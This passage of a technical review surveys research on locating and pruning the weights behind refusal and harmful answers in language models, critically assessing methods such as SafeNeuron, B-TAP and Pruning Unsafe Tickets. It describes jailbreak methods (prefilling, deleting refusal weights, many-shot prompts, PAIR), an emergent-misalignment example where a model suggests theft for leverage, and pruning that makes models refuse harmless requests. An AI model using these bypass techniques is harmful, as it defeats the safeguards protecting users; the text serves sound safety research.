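The overlap also depends on where the requests come from. Using SafeNeuron on Llama 3 8B, Li and colleagues added the datasets one at a time and recomputed the overlap (IoU) after removing utility neurons. When the last dataset added was one of the nine similar ones, the IoU fell by only 3.3% and appeared to be levelling off. When it was the dataset from the original SafeNeuron study, which comes from a different source, the IoU fell by 23.7%. The neurons flagged with ten datasets from ten different sources might well overlap less than those flagged with these ten.

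### Why Wanda sets overlap more

Wanda and SNIP scores both include the size of the weight, which is the same for every dataset, so Wanda's higher overlap must come from the factor that depends on the data. SNIP uses a separate gradient for every weight, so in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix the data can affect about 16.8 million numbers independently. Wanda uses one norm for each input, shared by all the weights in a column, so the data affect only 4,096 numbers.

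Those norms may also change little from one dataset to another. The few very large values in the residual stream probably keep some norms high on most kinds of text. The inputs also come only from the responses, and short refusals tend to be worded similarly whatever the request.

Higher overlap therefore doesn't mean Wanda is better at finding refusal weights. Magnitude pruning ignores the data, so it would flag the same weights for any dataset, with an IoU of exactly 1, and we would learn nothing about refusal from it. Convergent identifiability is informative only for a method that also meets the other two criteria.

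### Neurons, LoRA weights and layers

SafeNeuron selects neurons, which are whole rows or columns of a matrix. It removes each neuron in turn, measures how much the model's internal representation of a harmful request changes, and keeps the neurons that rank near the top for all 200 requests in a dataset. The IoU was between 0.48 and 0.62 on four models, but excluding the utility neurons lowered it to between 0.14 and 0.19. Selecting larger units did not give a more stable set of safety-specific parts.

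NLSR looks for safety weights in a LoRA addition instead of the model itself. It trains the addition on safety data, simplifies it and keeps the largest 20% of its weights. On Mistral 7B, the IoU across ten datasets was 0.01, and removing the utility weights lowered it to 0.001. Ten random sets, each containing 20% of the weights, would have an IoU of about $10^{-7}$, so 0.01 is well above chance, but for practical purposes each dataset produced a different region.

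The way LoRA represents a change may contribute to this. It stores the change as a product of two thin matrices, $BA$, and for any invertible matrix $R$,

$$BA=(BR)(R^{-1}A)$$

Two training runs could therefore change the model in exactly the same way but have different large entries in $A$ and $B$. This doesn't explain why the overlap was much higher on Llama 3 8B (0.39) and Qwen2.5 7B (0.45).

Li and colleagues could not reproduce the fourth method, SafeLayer, which looks for a block of consecutive layers. Its first stage compares the model's activations on pairs of harmless requests with those on pairs of one harmless and one harmful request. The two kinds of pair begin to diverge in the middle layers. Li and colleagues found this pattern with all ten datasets, but it is only predictive evidence.

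The second stage tests whether a block of layers affects behaviour by multiplying its weights by a constant and counting how many harmless but alarming-sounding questions, such as how to kill a Python process, the model refuses. The code for identifying refusals was not available, so Li and colleagues used phrase matching and a GPT-4 judge. The judge agreed closely with a human rater, but neither approach reproduced the original results. With two other sets of questions, the number of refusals by Llama 2 peaked at several different block endings, as far apart as layers 16 and 29. A single block of safety layers should have produced one peak in the same place each time.

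### Requests about one kind of harm

To test how much the topic of the data affects which weights are selected, Li and colleagues built datasets that each covered one kind of harm. For SNIP and Wanda, the harms were cybercrime, drugs, threats to national security, human trafficking and violence. They measured how similar each pair of datasets was in meaning and compared this with the overlap between the selected weights. For SNIP and Wanda, the correlation was between 0.51 and 0.77, so more similar topics tended to give more similar sets. For SafeNeuron, with 12 kinds of harm, it was only 0.12 to 0.28.

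The five datasets give only ten pairs, and the pairs are not independent because each dataset appears in four of them. For SNIP on Llama 2 7B, the correlation was not statistically significant even assuming independence. The results still suggest that some of the selected weights respond to the subject of a request as well as to the need to refuse it.

*Perturbation Probing* (2026) compared the 50 feed-forward neurons that mattered most for refusal in general with the 50 that mattered most for refusing requests about suicide. The two groups overlapped by 66%, but the most important neuron in the general group ranked below 500th for suicide-related requests. Ablating the general group changed 7 of 17 responses to these requests from unclear to a definite refusal, and did not weaken the refusals.

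Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) report much more stable results in *NeST*. They trained probes to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts and selected the feed-forward neurons with unusually large probe weights. Across ten models, the neurons chosen with two different datasets of harmful prompts had an average IoU of 0.90. Changing only the probe's random seed gave a lower average of 0.77.

This finding conflicts less with Li and colleagues' results than it seems, because it compares two sets instead of ten. If every set had the same core and no two shared any other neurons, as in the example above, a pairwise IoU of 0.90 would correspond to a ten-way IoU of about 0.65. That is close to the Wanda and SafeNeuron figures before utility weights are removed. Behrouzi and colleagues also used the same harmless prompts for both selections, which may have increased the overlap. Their evidence,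 like that of other probes, is only predictive.

### No fixed region, or several overlapping ones

The low overlap could mean that no fixed safety region exists. Refusal may depend on different weights for different requests, in which case pruning scores from each dataset would pick out only the weights involved in refusing that dataset's requests.

The other reading is that the model has more refusal weights than refusal requires. Several sets of weights could then contribute to refusal, and a method that selects the top 1% would find different ones on different datasets. Li and colleagues mention a related possibility, that other neurons take over when a developer freezes a safety region. This could help explain why freezing the refusal weights in Wei and colleagues' experiment did so little to preserve refusals.

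Some direct evidence of backups comes from *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), which searched for safety neurons in models that read both images and text. It repeated the search to find neurons that more dominant ones had masked. In Qwen2.5-VL, successive rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Across the models tested, ablating all the neurons found reduced refusals by only 9 to 33%, so most refusals must have relied on something else. In some models, the ablation mainly removed standard refusal phrases, not the decision to refuse.

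*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to have redundant safety mechanisms. When the researchers applied Wei and colleagues' set difference to these models and ablated the neurons it selected, accuracy on ordinary tasks fell further than in the original models. They interpret this as a sign of greater redundancy, but it could also mean that the training made safety and utility depend on more of the same neurons.

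Deletion experiments could distinguish the two readings. Li and colleagues compared the sets of weights without deleting them, so their results don't show whether the weights that differ between datasets matter for refusal. A researcher could take the refusal sets from two different sources and remove the weights they share, leaving sets $A$ and $B$. The next step would be to delete $A$, $B$ and then both, and measure the increase in the loss on refusals, $d$. The interaction between the two sets is

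$$I(A,B)=d(A\cup B)-d(A)-d(B)$$

If each set can compensate for the loss of the other, deleting both should do much more damage than expected from deleting each separately, so $I$ should be large and positive. If refusal uses different weights for different requests, deleting $A$ should mainly affect requests like those used to find it. If $A$ and $B$ are mostly noise, deleting them should have about the same effect as deleting random sets of equal size from the same matrices. Deleting only the shared weights would test whether a fixed region exists but has no sharp boundary. Each test would also need to measure utility.

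### Directions that safety shares with ordinary learning

Even if no stable set of individual safety weights exists, safety might still occupy its own subspace, a limited set of directions in which many weights change together. Ponkshe and colleagues found in their projection experiments that alignment directions amplify useful and harmful training alike. They also looked for a separate safety subspace by comparing three changes to a model's weights: the change from the base model to the aligned one, the change from fine-tuning the aligned model on mathematics problems, and the change from fine-tuning it on harmful answers.

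They took the main directions of each change and measured the overlap between two sets of directions, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, with

$$\frac{\lVert Q_1^\top Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)}$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of directions. This extends Wei and colleagues' measure $\phi$ to sets of different sizes. Two random subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space would give $\max(k_1,k_2)/d$.

Alignment makes a model safer and harmful fine-tuning makes it less safe, so if safety had its own subspace, both changes should lie largely within it. The changes from alignment, harmful fine-tuning and mathematics fine-tuning all overlapped with one another more than expected by chance, but the overlap between alignment and harmful fine-tuning was not the largest in any layer of the five models. In the aligned models, the mathematics and harmful changes were the most similar pair. Ponkshe and colleagues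 also trained base models only on safe responses. In those models, the safety change was more similar to the mathematics change than to the harmful one.

Both fine-tuning runs started from the same aligned model and used the same training procedure, while alignment started from the base model. This weakens the comparison, because the shared starting point could make the two fine-tuning changes similar for reasons unrelated to safety. It does not explain the results for the safety-trained models as easily, because the mathematics and harmful runs again had the same starting point but differed in how similar their changes were to the safety change.

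Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate region in the activations either. They compared the main directions of activation on mathematics problems with those on two sets of harmful prompts. The directions for the two harmful sets were not consistently more similar to each other than to those for the mathematics problems. This test uses the directions in which activations vary most, so it could miss a direction that strongly affects refusal but accounts for little of the variation.

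The result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier finding that erasing one direction stops refusals. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions can control refusal in a given model, but they dispute the stronger assumption that safety has its own stable subspace, which developers can edit without affecting what the model has learned. Some defences against harmful fine-tuning depend on this assumption. Their tests cover only linear subspaces, so safety could still have a separate nonlinear representation.

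### Weights that support or oppose refusal

Absolute scores can flag the same weights across datasets even when some of those weights support refusal and others work against it. *Imprint Reader* (Chen, Lin and Shao, 2026) tested whether several methods could both raise and lower refusals on request by deleting parts of Qwen3-14B.

Their own method uses a second copy of the model, the Reader, which they trained to describe in words what a change to its weights has taught it. They gave the Reader one of two descriptions, either that it had learned to refuse dangerous requests or that it had become more willing to comply with them. They then computed the gradient $g$ of the loss on that description and multiplied it by the weights $w$ of the original model. For each row $r$ of a matrix, the score is

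$$D_r=\sum_j w_{rj}\,g_{rj}$$

which is a signed SNIP score added up over the row. They first kept the 50,000 rows with the strongest gradients specific to the description, and from these deleted the rows with the most negative scores.

The original model refused 57.9% of 1,253 harmful prompts. Deleting 0.5% of the rows (10,445) raised the rate to 64.1% when the description of stronger safety was used to choose them, and lowered it to 55.4% when the description of weaker safety was used. At the same levels of deletion, most of the comparison methods (Wanda, ActSVD, a version of the set difference and random deletion) moved refusals in the same direction for both goals or left them near the original rate. Wanda and ActSVD also produced a lot of garbled text. The same procedure failed when the gradients came from the original model instead of the Reader, so signed scores alone were not enough.

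The changes amount to about 78 more refusals in one case and 31 fewer in the other. Each rate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the evidence for the decrease is weak. A phrase-matching judge counted the refusals. The published results for this method don't include harmless prompts, so the model may also have started refusing more of those.

The comparison also puts Wei and colleagues' methods at a disadvantage. They designed the set difference to select individual weights using gradients, but Chen and colleagues deleted whole rows, which they scored using activations. The set difference's failure in this test doesn't show that the original version would fail.

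The effect is also in the opposite direction from what the Taylor expansion implies. Deleting a row with a negative score should raise the loss on the description, so the change to the model should fit the description less well. Yet refusals increased when the description was about refusing more. The expansion may not hold for a change as large as deleting a whole row, but the mismatch makes it unclear why the method works. The Reader was also unreliable at the task it was trained for. With 100 attempts at each unfamiliar weight change, it produced at least one correct description for 16% of changes in behaviour and 2% of newly learned facts.

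## Removing the weights that support harmful answers

A model can still write harmful answers when a jailbreak gets past its refusals, so deleting the weights that produce those answers might protect it better than strengthening its refusals. Orgad and colleagues used a method they call B-TAP to look for these weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. They present B-TAP as a way to study how models are organised, not as a defence ready for use.

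### How B-TAP chooses weights

B-TAP needs examples of harmful answers, which a safety-trained model rarely writes. Orgad and colleagues therefore made a jailbroken copy of each model, using Wei and colleagues' method to delete its refusal weights. They collected each copy's answers to 412 AdvBench requests and set aside another 100 requests for choosing settings.

They then computed signed SNIP scores for the original model on these answers and listed the weights with the most negative scores, which support the harmful answers, as candidates for deletion. They removed from this list any weight with a high absolute SNIP score on 412 everyday instructions from Alpaca, then set the remaining candidates to zero without retraining the model.

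Scores worked much better on plain-text examples than on examples with the markers that normally separate the user's message from the reply. Orgad and colleagues suspect that the markers make the scores pick out weights that handle the layout of a conversation.

To set the length of the two lists, they found settings that made the model almost harmless on the 100 reserved requests, then chose the one with the highest accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The chosen settings deleted about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, which would be 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Wei and colleagues had deleted up to 3% to end refusals.

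Much of the difference in size comes from how the weights were scored, so the small number does not show that harmful answers use fewer weights than refusals do. Orgad and colleagues also deleted the weights with the most positive scores on harmful answers, which work against those answers. This removed most refusals in Llama and Qwen 14B. Wei and colleagues' method needed about 2,600 times as many weights for a similar effect. In Llama, the two sets of refusal weights overlapped by only 0.02%.

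### Harmful answers under attack

Orgad and colleagues measured harm with StrongREJECT, a classifier that scores a response from 0 to 1 by how far it complies with the request and how specific and relevant its help is. Garbled text scores low, so StrongREJECT avoids the main weakness of phrase matching. The tests used several jailbreaks. Prefilling supplies the opening words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. Refusal ablation deletes the refusal weights. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which the assistant obeys harmful requests.

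| Attack | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 0.58 → 0.05 | 0.17 → 0.01 | 0.21 → 0.01 |
| Prefilling and refusal ablation | 0.79 → 0.14 | 0.64 → 0.03 | 0.66 → 0.06 |
| Translation with a role-play prompt | 0.24 → 0.00 | 0.15 → 0.00 | 0.34 → 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.30 → 0.04 | 0.20 → 0.08 | 0.22 → 0.15 |
| Many-shot, 256 exchanges | 0.43 → 0.24 | 0.29 → 0.02 | 0.24 → 0.01 |

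The figures in the top two rows are optimistic because each is the best result on the reserved AdvBench requests among settings that lowered TriviaQA accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. HEx-PHI was not used to choose weights or settings. On that benchmark, under the strongest attack, which combined prefilling with refusal ablation, the pruned Llama still scored 0.35, compared with 0.67 for the intact model. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46, the higher score coming from the 32B model, which still gave a good deal of harmful help. Pruning also failed to help Llama against a many-shot prompt with 16 exchanges, where its score was 0.22 before pruning and 0.25 after.

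Removing the weights modestly reduced the models' ordinary abilities. Llama's TriviaQA accuracy fell from 68% to 64%, and its average on six reasoning benchmarks fell from 63% to 58%. Qwen 14B lost 4 points on both measures. Wei and colleagues' Llama 2 model also lost about 5 points when they deleted 2.1% of its weights, so deleting very few weights can still lower accuracy by several points.

### Random, next-ranked and factual weights

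To test whether deleting any 40,000 weights would have the same effect, Orgad and colleagues deleted random weights, matching the original deletion in the number taken from each matrix and the distribution of weight sizes. Neither harmfulness nor utility changed, so the number and size of the weights do not explain the original effect. But the test is easy to pass, because nearly all individual weights in a large model are dispensable.

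A harder test kept the selected weights and deleted the same number from just below them in the ranking. This also reduced harmfulness, but always by less than deleting the selected weights did. The difference was largest in the Qwen models and under the strongest attack. The ranking is evidently still informative below the cutoff, and the cutoff does not mark the boundary of a mechanism. In Llama, deleting the next-ranked weights also damaged general ability more than deleting the top ones did, most visibly in instruction following.

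The third control tested whether B-TAP can isolate any ability it is applied to. The researchers scored weights on the models' answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions and deleted those that supported the answers. Factual accuracy and harmfulness then fell roughly in proportion in all three models. B-TAP therefore did not isolate factual knowledge the way it had isolated harmful answers.

This comparison is somewhat uneven. Harmful instructions need facts to be useful, so a model that loses its facts should also become less harmful, but it can lose the tendency to help criminals and keep its facts. Another kind of response, such as legal advice or poetry, would be a closer comparison. Orgad and colleagues accept that other abilities may be separable too.

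### Transfer between kinds of harm

Different kinds of harmful answers seem to depend on some of the same weights. Orgad and colleagues built scoring sets that contained one category of AdvBench request and excluded another, then tested the pruned model only on the excluded category. For example, if the test was about privacy, the malware set could not include a request for malware that steals personal data. Deleting the weights selected for any one category substantially reduced harmful answers in all the others. The weights selected for different harms also overlapped more with one another than with those selected for trivia questions.

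Li and colleagues found that the refusal weights selected with different datasets had little in common once they excluded utility weights. This is compatible with transfer, which requires only that the sets of weights share some influential members or affect the same later computation. Part of the transfer may also come from the similar style of the scoring examples, which are all compliant answers to AdvBench requests. Some of the shared weights may support that style of compliance whatever the subject.

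### How training changes separability

Orgad and colleagues think alignment training gathers the weights behind harmful answers into a small set. They tested this on OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness that pruning achieved without lowering TriviaQA accuracy by more than 5 percentage points.

| OLMo-3 stage | Prefilling | Prefilling and refusal ablation |
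|---|---|---|
| Initial pretraining | 37% | – |
| Midtraining | 46% | – |
| Long-context training | 70% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| Preference training | 98% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses. Preference training (here direct preference optimization, or DPO) then trains it to favour the better of two responses. After supervised fine-tuning alone, pruning seemed to work well against prefilling, but most of the benefit disappeared once the researchers also ablated refusal. Pruning at that stage had mainly made the model refuse more, raising its refusal rate under prefilling from 46% to 96%. From preference training onward, most of the benefit remained after refusal ablation.

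Reinforcement learning did not increase separability further. With a permitted accuracy loss of 10 points instead of 5, the reduction was 96% after reinforcement learning and 94% after preference training. These losses are not trivial, because OLMo's accuracy started at only about 44%.

Other models mostly fit the pattern. With prefilling and a 5-point limit, the reduction was 92% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 48% in its pretrained version. Under the combined attack, it was only 12% in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training. The pretrained Qwen models are an exception, with reductions of about 93%. They already refused 40% to 48% of prefilled requests, so their training data probably included refusals. Size also mattered, since the researchers could not separate harmful answers from utility in the smallest Qwen model, which has 1.5 billion weights.

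The evidence that preference training causes the change comes from one sequence of checkpoints, where each stage also brings new data and more training. Orgad and colleagues say a controlled experiment would be needed to tell these causes apart. Pretrained models also don't reliably follow instructions, so to include them in the comparison, the researchers gave them the first ten tokens of a jailbroken chat model's answer and let them finish it. The resulting examples may be poorer, which could make harmful answers look harder to separate.

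### Producing, refusing, explaining and detecting harm

A model that can't write malware might still recognise a request for it. Orgad and colleagues tested this by asking pruned models to answer harmful requests, explain why the requests were harmful, and classify requests as harmful or harmless.

| Measure | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0–1)* | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
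| Harmful requests refused | 85% → 99% | 100% → 100% |
| Quality of explanations (1–5)* | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Harmful requests called harmful* | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful* | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |

The asterisks mark results obtained with prefilling, which was necessary because the pruned models refused nearly everything that mentioned harm. The pruned Qwen, for instance, refused to explain in 99% of cases and to classify in 91%, while the intact model almost never refused either task.

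The model clearly stores some of its information about harm outside the weights behind harmful answers. However, the paper's description of detection as almost intact is too generous for Llama, which classified nearly a third of harmless requests as harmful after pruning. The average of its accuracies on harmful and harmless requests fell from about 98% to 84%.

Orgad and colleagues also report a double dissociation, a term from the study of brain injuries for cases where one injury impairs ability A but spares B, and another does the reverse. Deleting the weights for harmful answers left refusal intact, and deleting refusal weights left the models able to write harmful answers. However, a single control that runs from compliance to refusal would produce the same pattern, since pushing it one way gives more refusals and the other way more harmful answers. The better evidence for two mechanisms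 is that pruning still reduced harmfulness after the researchers had ablated refusal.

The other abilities were harder to separate. Deleting refusal weights with Wei and colleagues' method made Qwen give fluent but absurd explanations, such as that a request to pirate software was harmful because "pirate software" is ambiguous. Deleting the weights behind explanations raised Qwen's harmfulness score under prefilling from 0.17 to 0.51. Removing detection from Qwen did little other damage, but in Llama, detection, trivia accuracy and coherence collapsed together. Yet the sets of weights chosen for different abilities hardly overlapped, with an IoU below 0.033 for every pair, so low overlap is poor evidence that two abilities don't depend on each other.

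Another experiment tested whether each mechanism sits in a few neighbouring layers. Deleting only the refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers, out of 32 to 64, had as much effect as deleting all of them. The weights behind harmful answers are few but widely scattered. In Llama, getting the full effect required deleting those in a block of 16 layers, half the model, and no block of up to half the layers was enough in either Qwen model.

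### Safety and general caution

A pruned model can give fewer harmful answers because it has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it refuses more of everything. To test for broader refusal, Orgad and colleagues used harmless questions about finance, where models also learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. Llama's refusal rate on these questions rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered about 90% of them at length, but the 14B model opened with an apology in 73% of cases and the 32B model in 46%.

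Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two effects. Suppose a model refuses whenever a request seems more harmful than some threshold. Extra caution lowers the threshold, which raises the refusal rate $R$ on harmful and harmless requests together. If perceived harmfulness follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both groups, the distance between the groups is

$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(R_{\text{harmful}})-\Phi^{-1}(R_{\text{harmless}})$$

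where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A change in caution alone leaves $d'$ as it was, while better discrimination raises it.

Pruning lowers Llama's $d'$ from about 3.0 to 1.8, calculated from its refusal rates on AdvBench (85% before pruning, 99% after) and on the finance questions. By this measure, Llama became more cautious and worse at telling the two kinds of request apart. The estimate is rough because a refusal rate near 100% is hard to convert precisely and the finance questions are a deliberately difficult case. It covers only refusals, so it doesn't contradict the finding that pruning also weakens the harmful answers themselves.

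Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed this side effect. TriviaQA and the reasoning tests contain few questions that resemble something a model should refuse, and the everyday instructions that B-TAP uses to protect utility exclude safety-related examples.

### Recovery after fine-tuning

Pruning does not erase the knowledge behind a harmful answer. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on just 30 harmful examples, much of the harmful behaviour returned. StrongREJECT often gave these models' answers nearly the same score as those of unpruned models with the same fine-tuning, so the researchers had another language model rate how useful each answer would be to a criminal, from 1 to 10. The median for the unpruned models was 9. The pruned models gave more answers rated between 1 and 4, which looked like harmful advice but had little content. When asked to build a tool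 for writing fake reviews, an unpruned model gave a full specification, while the pruned one gave a name and a one-sentence description.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it this way, so B-TAP would at most make misuse of an open model somewhat harder. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments show only that the deleted weights are necessary for harmful answers, not that they are sufficient.

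### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one subject can make it behave badly on unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment. One model in these experiments learned to give bad medical advice. When a user then wrote that she was fed up with her husband, it suggested stealing from him to gain leverage. If different kinds of bad behaviour share weights, training that strengthens one kind would strengthen the others, which could explain the effect.

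Orgad and colleagues tested this with three existing datasets of bad advice, on medicine, extreme sports and finance. Each has 6,000 examples, of which they used 5,000 for fine-tuning and 1,000 for finding weights:

1. They fine-tuned the original model on the 5,000 examples.
2. The fine-tuned model answered the other 1,000 prompts.
3. They computed signed SNIP scores on those answers, protected the weights needed for ordinary tasks, and deleted the selected weights from the original model.
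4. They fine-tuned this pruned model on the 5,000 examples and compared it with the unpruned one.

A response counted as emergent misalignment only if a judging model classified it as misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the fine-tuning data. Without the last condition, risky financial advice from a model trained on it would have inflated the result.

Pruning substantially reduced emergent misalignment. The pruned model in the example above suggested couples' therapy. In most cases pruning worked about as well when the weights were selected with data from a different subject, while deleting random weights of similar size had no effect. Pruned models learned the narrow bad behaviour as thoroughly as unpruned ones, even on the prompts used to select the weights. So pruning limited how far the behaviour spread rather than simply stopping the models from learning. It usually preserved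 utility, although Qwen 14B got much worse at coding after the researchers deleted the weights selected with the sports data.

Deleting the weights from the main experiment, which support answers to harmful requests, had a much smaller effect on emergent misalignment, reducing it only in some cases. Complying with a harmful request and volunteering bad advice therefore seem to depend on at least partly different weights. Each behavior may have a mechanism that works across subjects, but the results don't support a single mechanism for all harmful output.

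### Pruning as a defence

Si, Li and colleagues (2026) designed the method in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* for practical use. It needs no gradients, and its faster version prunes a 7-billion-weight Mistral model in under eight minutes. They send the model unsafe prompts, sort its responses into safe and unsafe with a classifier, and select 32 varied examples of each. For every weight, they compute a Wanda score on each group, using only the response tokens, and divide the unsafe score by the safe one. They then find the matrix whose highest ratios have the largest sum, delete 10% of its weights, recompute the scores, and repeat until they have removed about 3% of the model.

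The ratio has a consequence that Si and colleagues don't discuss. Both Wanda scores contain the size of the weight, so it cancels:

$$\frac{|W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j^{\text{unsafe}}\rVert}{|W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j^{\text{safe}}\rVert}=\frac{\lVert X_j^{\text{unsafe}}\rVert}{\lVert X_j^{\text{safe}}\rVert}$$

Every weight in a column gets the same ratio, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero, so the method in effect ranks inputs by how much stronger they are in unsafe responses. In the three Mistral models, it pruned only matrices that come last in an attention or feed-forward block. In the last matrix of a feed-forward block, each column holds the outgoing weights of one neuron, so the method comes close to removing whole neurons.

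Pruning gradually was essential. Deleting 3% of the weights in one step left 11.2% of Mistral 7B's responses unsafe and cut its utility score from 8.07 to 2.70 out of 10. The best results came from a search that compared several pruning sequences:

| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral Nemo | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
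| Mistral Small | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 8.0% → 0.7% | 40.2% → 43.0% | 7.40 → 6.97 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.7% → 1.0% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.35 → 6.48 |
| Llama 3 8B, further trained | 20.2% → 3.7% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.61 → 7.13 |

The harmless requests were chosen to look suspicious, so these refusal rates are higher than they would be in everyday use. On the harmful requests in HarmBench, Mistral 7B's refusal rate rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. Combined with its refusals of harmless requests, this gives a $d'$ of 0.9 before pruning and 1.6 after. If the model had only become more cautious, it would have refused about 73% of the harmless requests, but it refused 46%. Part of the gain therefore seems to come from better distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, although the model also wrongly refused twice as many requests as before. The Llama 3 model, which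 had lost much of its safety training in later fine-tuning, improved on both harmful and harmless requests.

These figures probably understate the remaining harm. A response counts as unsafe only if the classifier flags it and it contains no phrase from a list that includes "illegal" and "unethical". Harmful instructions that follow a warning that they are illegal would therefore count as safe. The classifier also catches only 69% of unsafe content in its developer's tests. Jailbreaks remained a problem too. PAIR, an attack that uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite the request, succeeded 54.0% of the time before pruning and 21.8% after.

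The choice of data may explain the extra refusals. The prompts come from a collection of unsafe requests, so many of the "safe" responses are probably refusals. Comparing unsafe answers with refusals protects the inputs that are strong in refusals, but does little to protect those needed for ordinary help.

### Ordinary compression as a defence

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, applied standard Wanda pruning to the attention blocks of three 7-billion-weight chat models, without trying to identify harmful weights. They tested the models on 225 harmful tasks, each placed in ten jailbreak prompts. At 20% sparsity, Llama 2 refused 8.5% more often on average, but at 30% it refused less often than the unpruned model. Vicuna improved moderately, while Mistral, which had refused least to begin with, hardly changed.

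The other tests by Hasan and colleagues add little support. When they put AdvBench requests into the same jailbreak prompts, Llama 2 failed to refuse 21 of 5,720 before pruning and 14 at 20% sparsity, so there was almost no room for improvement. They also ran the suffix attack on ten requests. It succeeded four times against the intact model, never at 30% sparsity, and four times at 40%. They report a p-value of 0.03 for the result at 30%, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small samples, gives 0.09. They also tried four sparsity levels, which makes one favourable result more likely by chance.

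They suggest that pruning makes a model less easily distracted by the text around a harmful request. In the pruned Llama 2, more of the attention from the request's words went to other words in the request, and less went to the jailbreak text. The share going to the request peaked at 20% sparsity, as did refusals. The pruned model also assigned the jailbreak prompts lower probability than the intact model did. Both results fit the explanation, but with only four sparsity levels, the matching peaks could be a coincidence, and no experiment changed the attention directly to test whether this affected refusals.

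Hasan and colleagues conclude from general benchmarks that pruning hardly affected the models' abilities. At 20% sparsity, Llama 2's score on the MMLU exam fell only from 48.3% to 47.5%. They did not test whether the pruned models also refused more harmless requests, so the higher refusal rate could reflect general caution. Their judge also counted every attempt at a harmful task as a successful jailbreak, even if the answer was wrong or useless, so a model that refused more often would score as safer whether or not its remaining answers were any less dangerous.

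## Locating hazardous knowledge

Orgad and colleagues could not use B-TAP to isolate factual knowledge as they had isolated harmful answers, but they tested it only on general trivia. Other researchers have used scores based on activations or gradients to remove whole skills and, more recently, hazardous knowledge. Removing an ability or body of knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest is called unlearning. It usually requires a "forget" set of texts representing what the model should lose and a "retain" set representing what it should keep.

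### Removing a skill by pruning neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, score each neuron $n$ by how active it is on the forget set compared with the retain set:

$$I(D,n)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}|z_n(d)|,\qquad \mathrm{Score}(n)=\frac{I(D_{\text{forget}},n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}},n)+\epsilon}$$

Here $z_n(d)$ is the neuron's activation on input $d$, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Most neurons have activations near zero on most inputs, so the score is based on the assumption that a neuron matters when its activation is far from zero. The mean absolute value gave good results more reliably than the share of positive activations, the root mean square or the standard deviation.

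Like Wanda, the score needs only forward passes and ignores later layers, but it also leaves out the neuron's outgoing weights. A ratio can be high even for a neuron that does very little. With a tiny $\epsilon$, a neuron with importance 0.02 on the forget set and 0.001 on the retain set scores 20, while one with importance 0.4 and 0.1 scores only 4. Wei and colleagues' set difference avoids this problem because it considers only weights with a high score on the target behaviour.

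Pochinkov and Schoots deleted the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores on the pruned model, and repeated this 50 times. This worked slightly better than choosing all the neurons at once, perhaps because recalculation can identify neurons that take over from deleted ones.

The experiments covered four families of language model with up to 6.9 billion weights: Meta's OPT and Galactica, EleutherAI's Pythia, and RoBERTa, which fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. The main task was to remove the models' ability to predict computer code while keeping their ability to predict general text. In the largest OPT model, accuracy at predicting the next token of code fell by about 35% when accuracy on general text fell by 5%, and by about 80% when general accuracy fell by 20%. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages was harder. In image classifiers,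 by contrast, recognition of birds separated well from recognition of everything else.

The same method also reduced toxic writing. Deleting 6.5% of the attention neurons in GPT-2 Large cut the share of toxic outputs from 3.5% to 0.3%, and perplexity rose only from 18.0 to 18.5.

### Feed-forward and attention neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots pruned either feed-forward neurons or attention neurons, their term for the individual values that an attention head passes on. The table gives the largest gap, in percentage points, between the accuracy lost on code and the accuracy lost on general text at any stage of pruning.

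| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica 1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa 355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Feed-forward neurons were more selective in every model except Pythia. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest this is because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off some activations at each step. OPT and Galactica had dropout in their feed-forward layers, and Pythia had none. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make neurons less selective, since a network trained with it can't rely on any single neuron and might spread each skill over many. Only one of the four families lacked dropout, and the families differ in other ways too, so testing this explanation would require training the same model with and without dropout.

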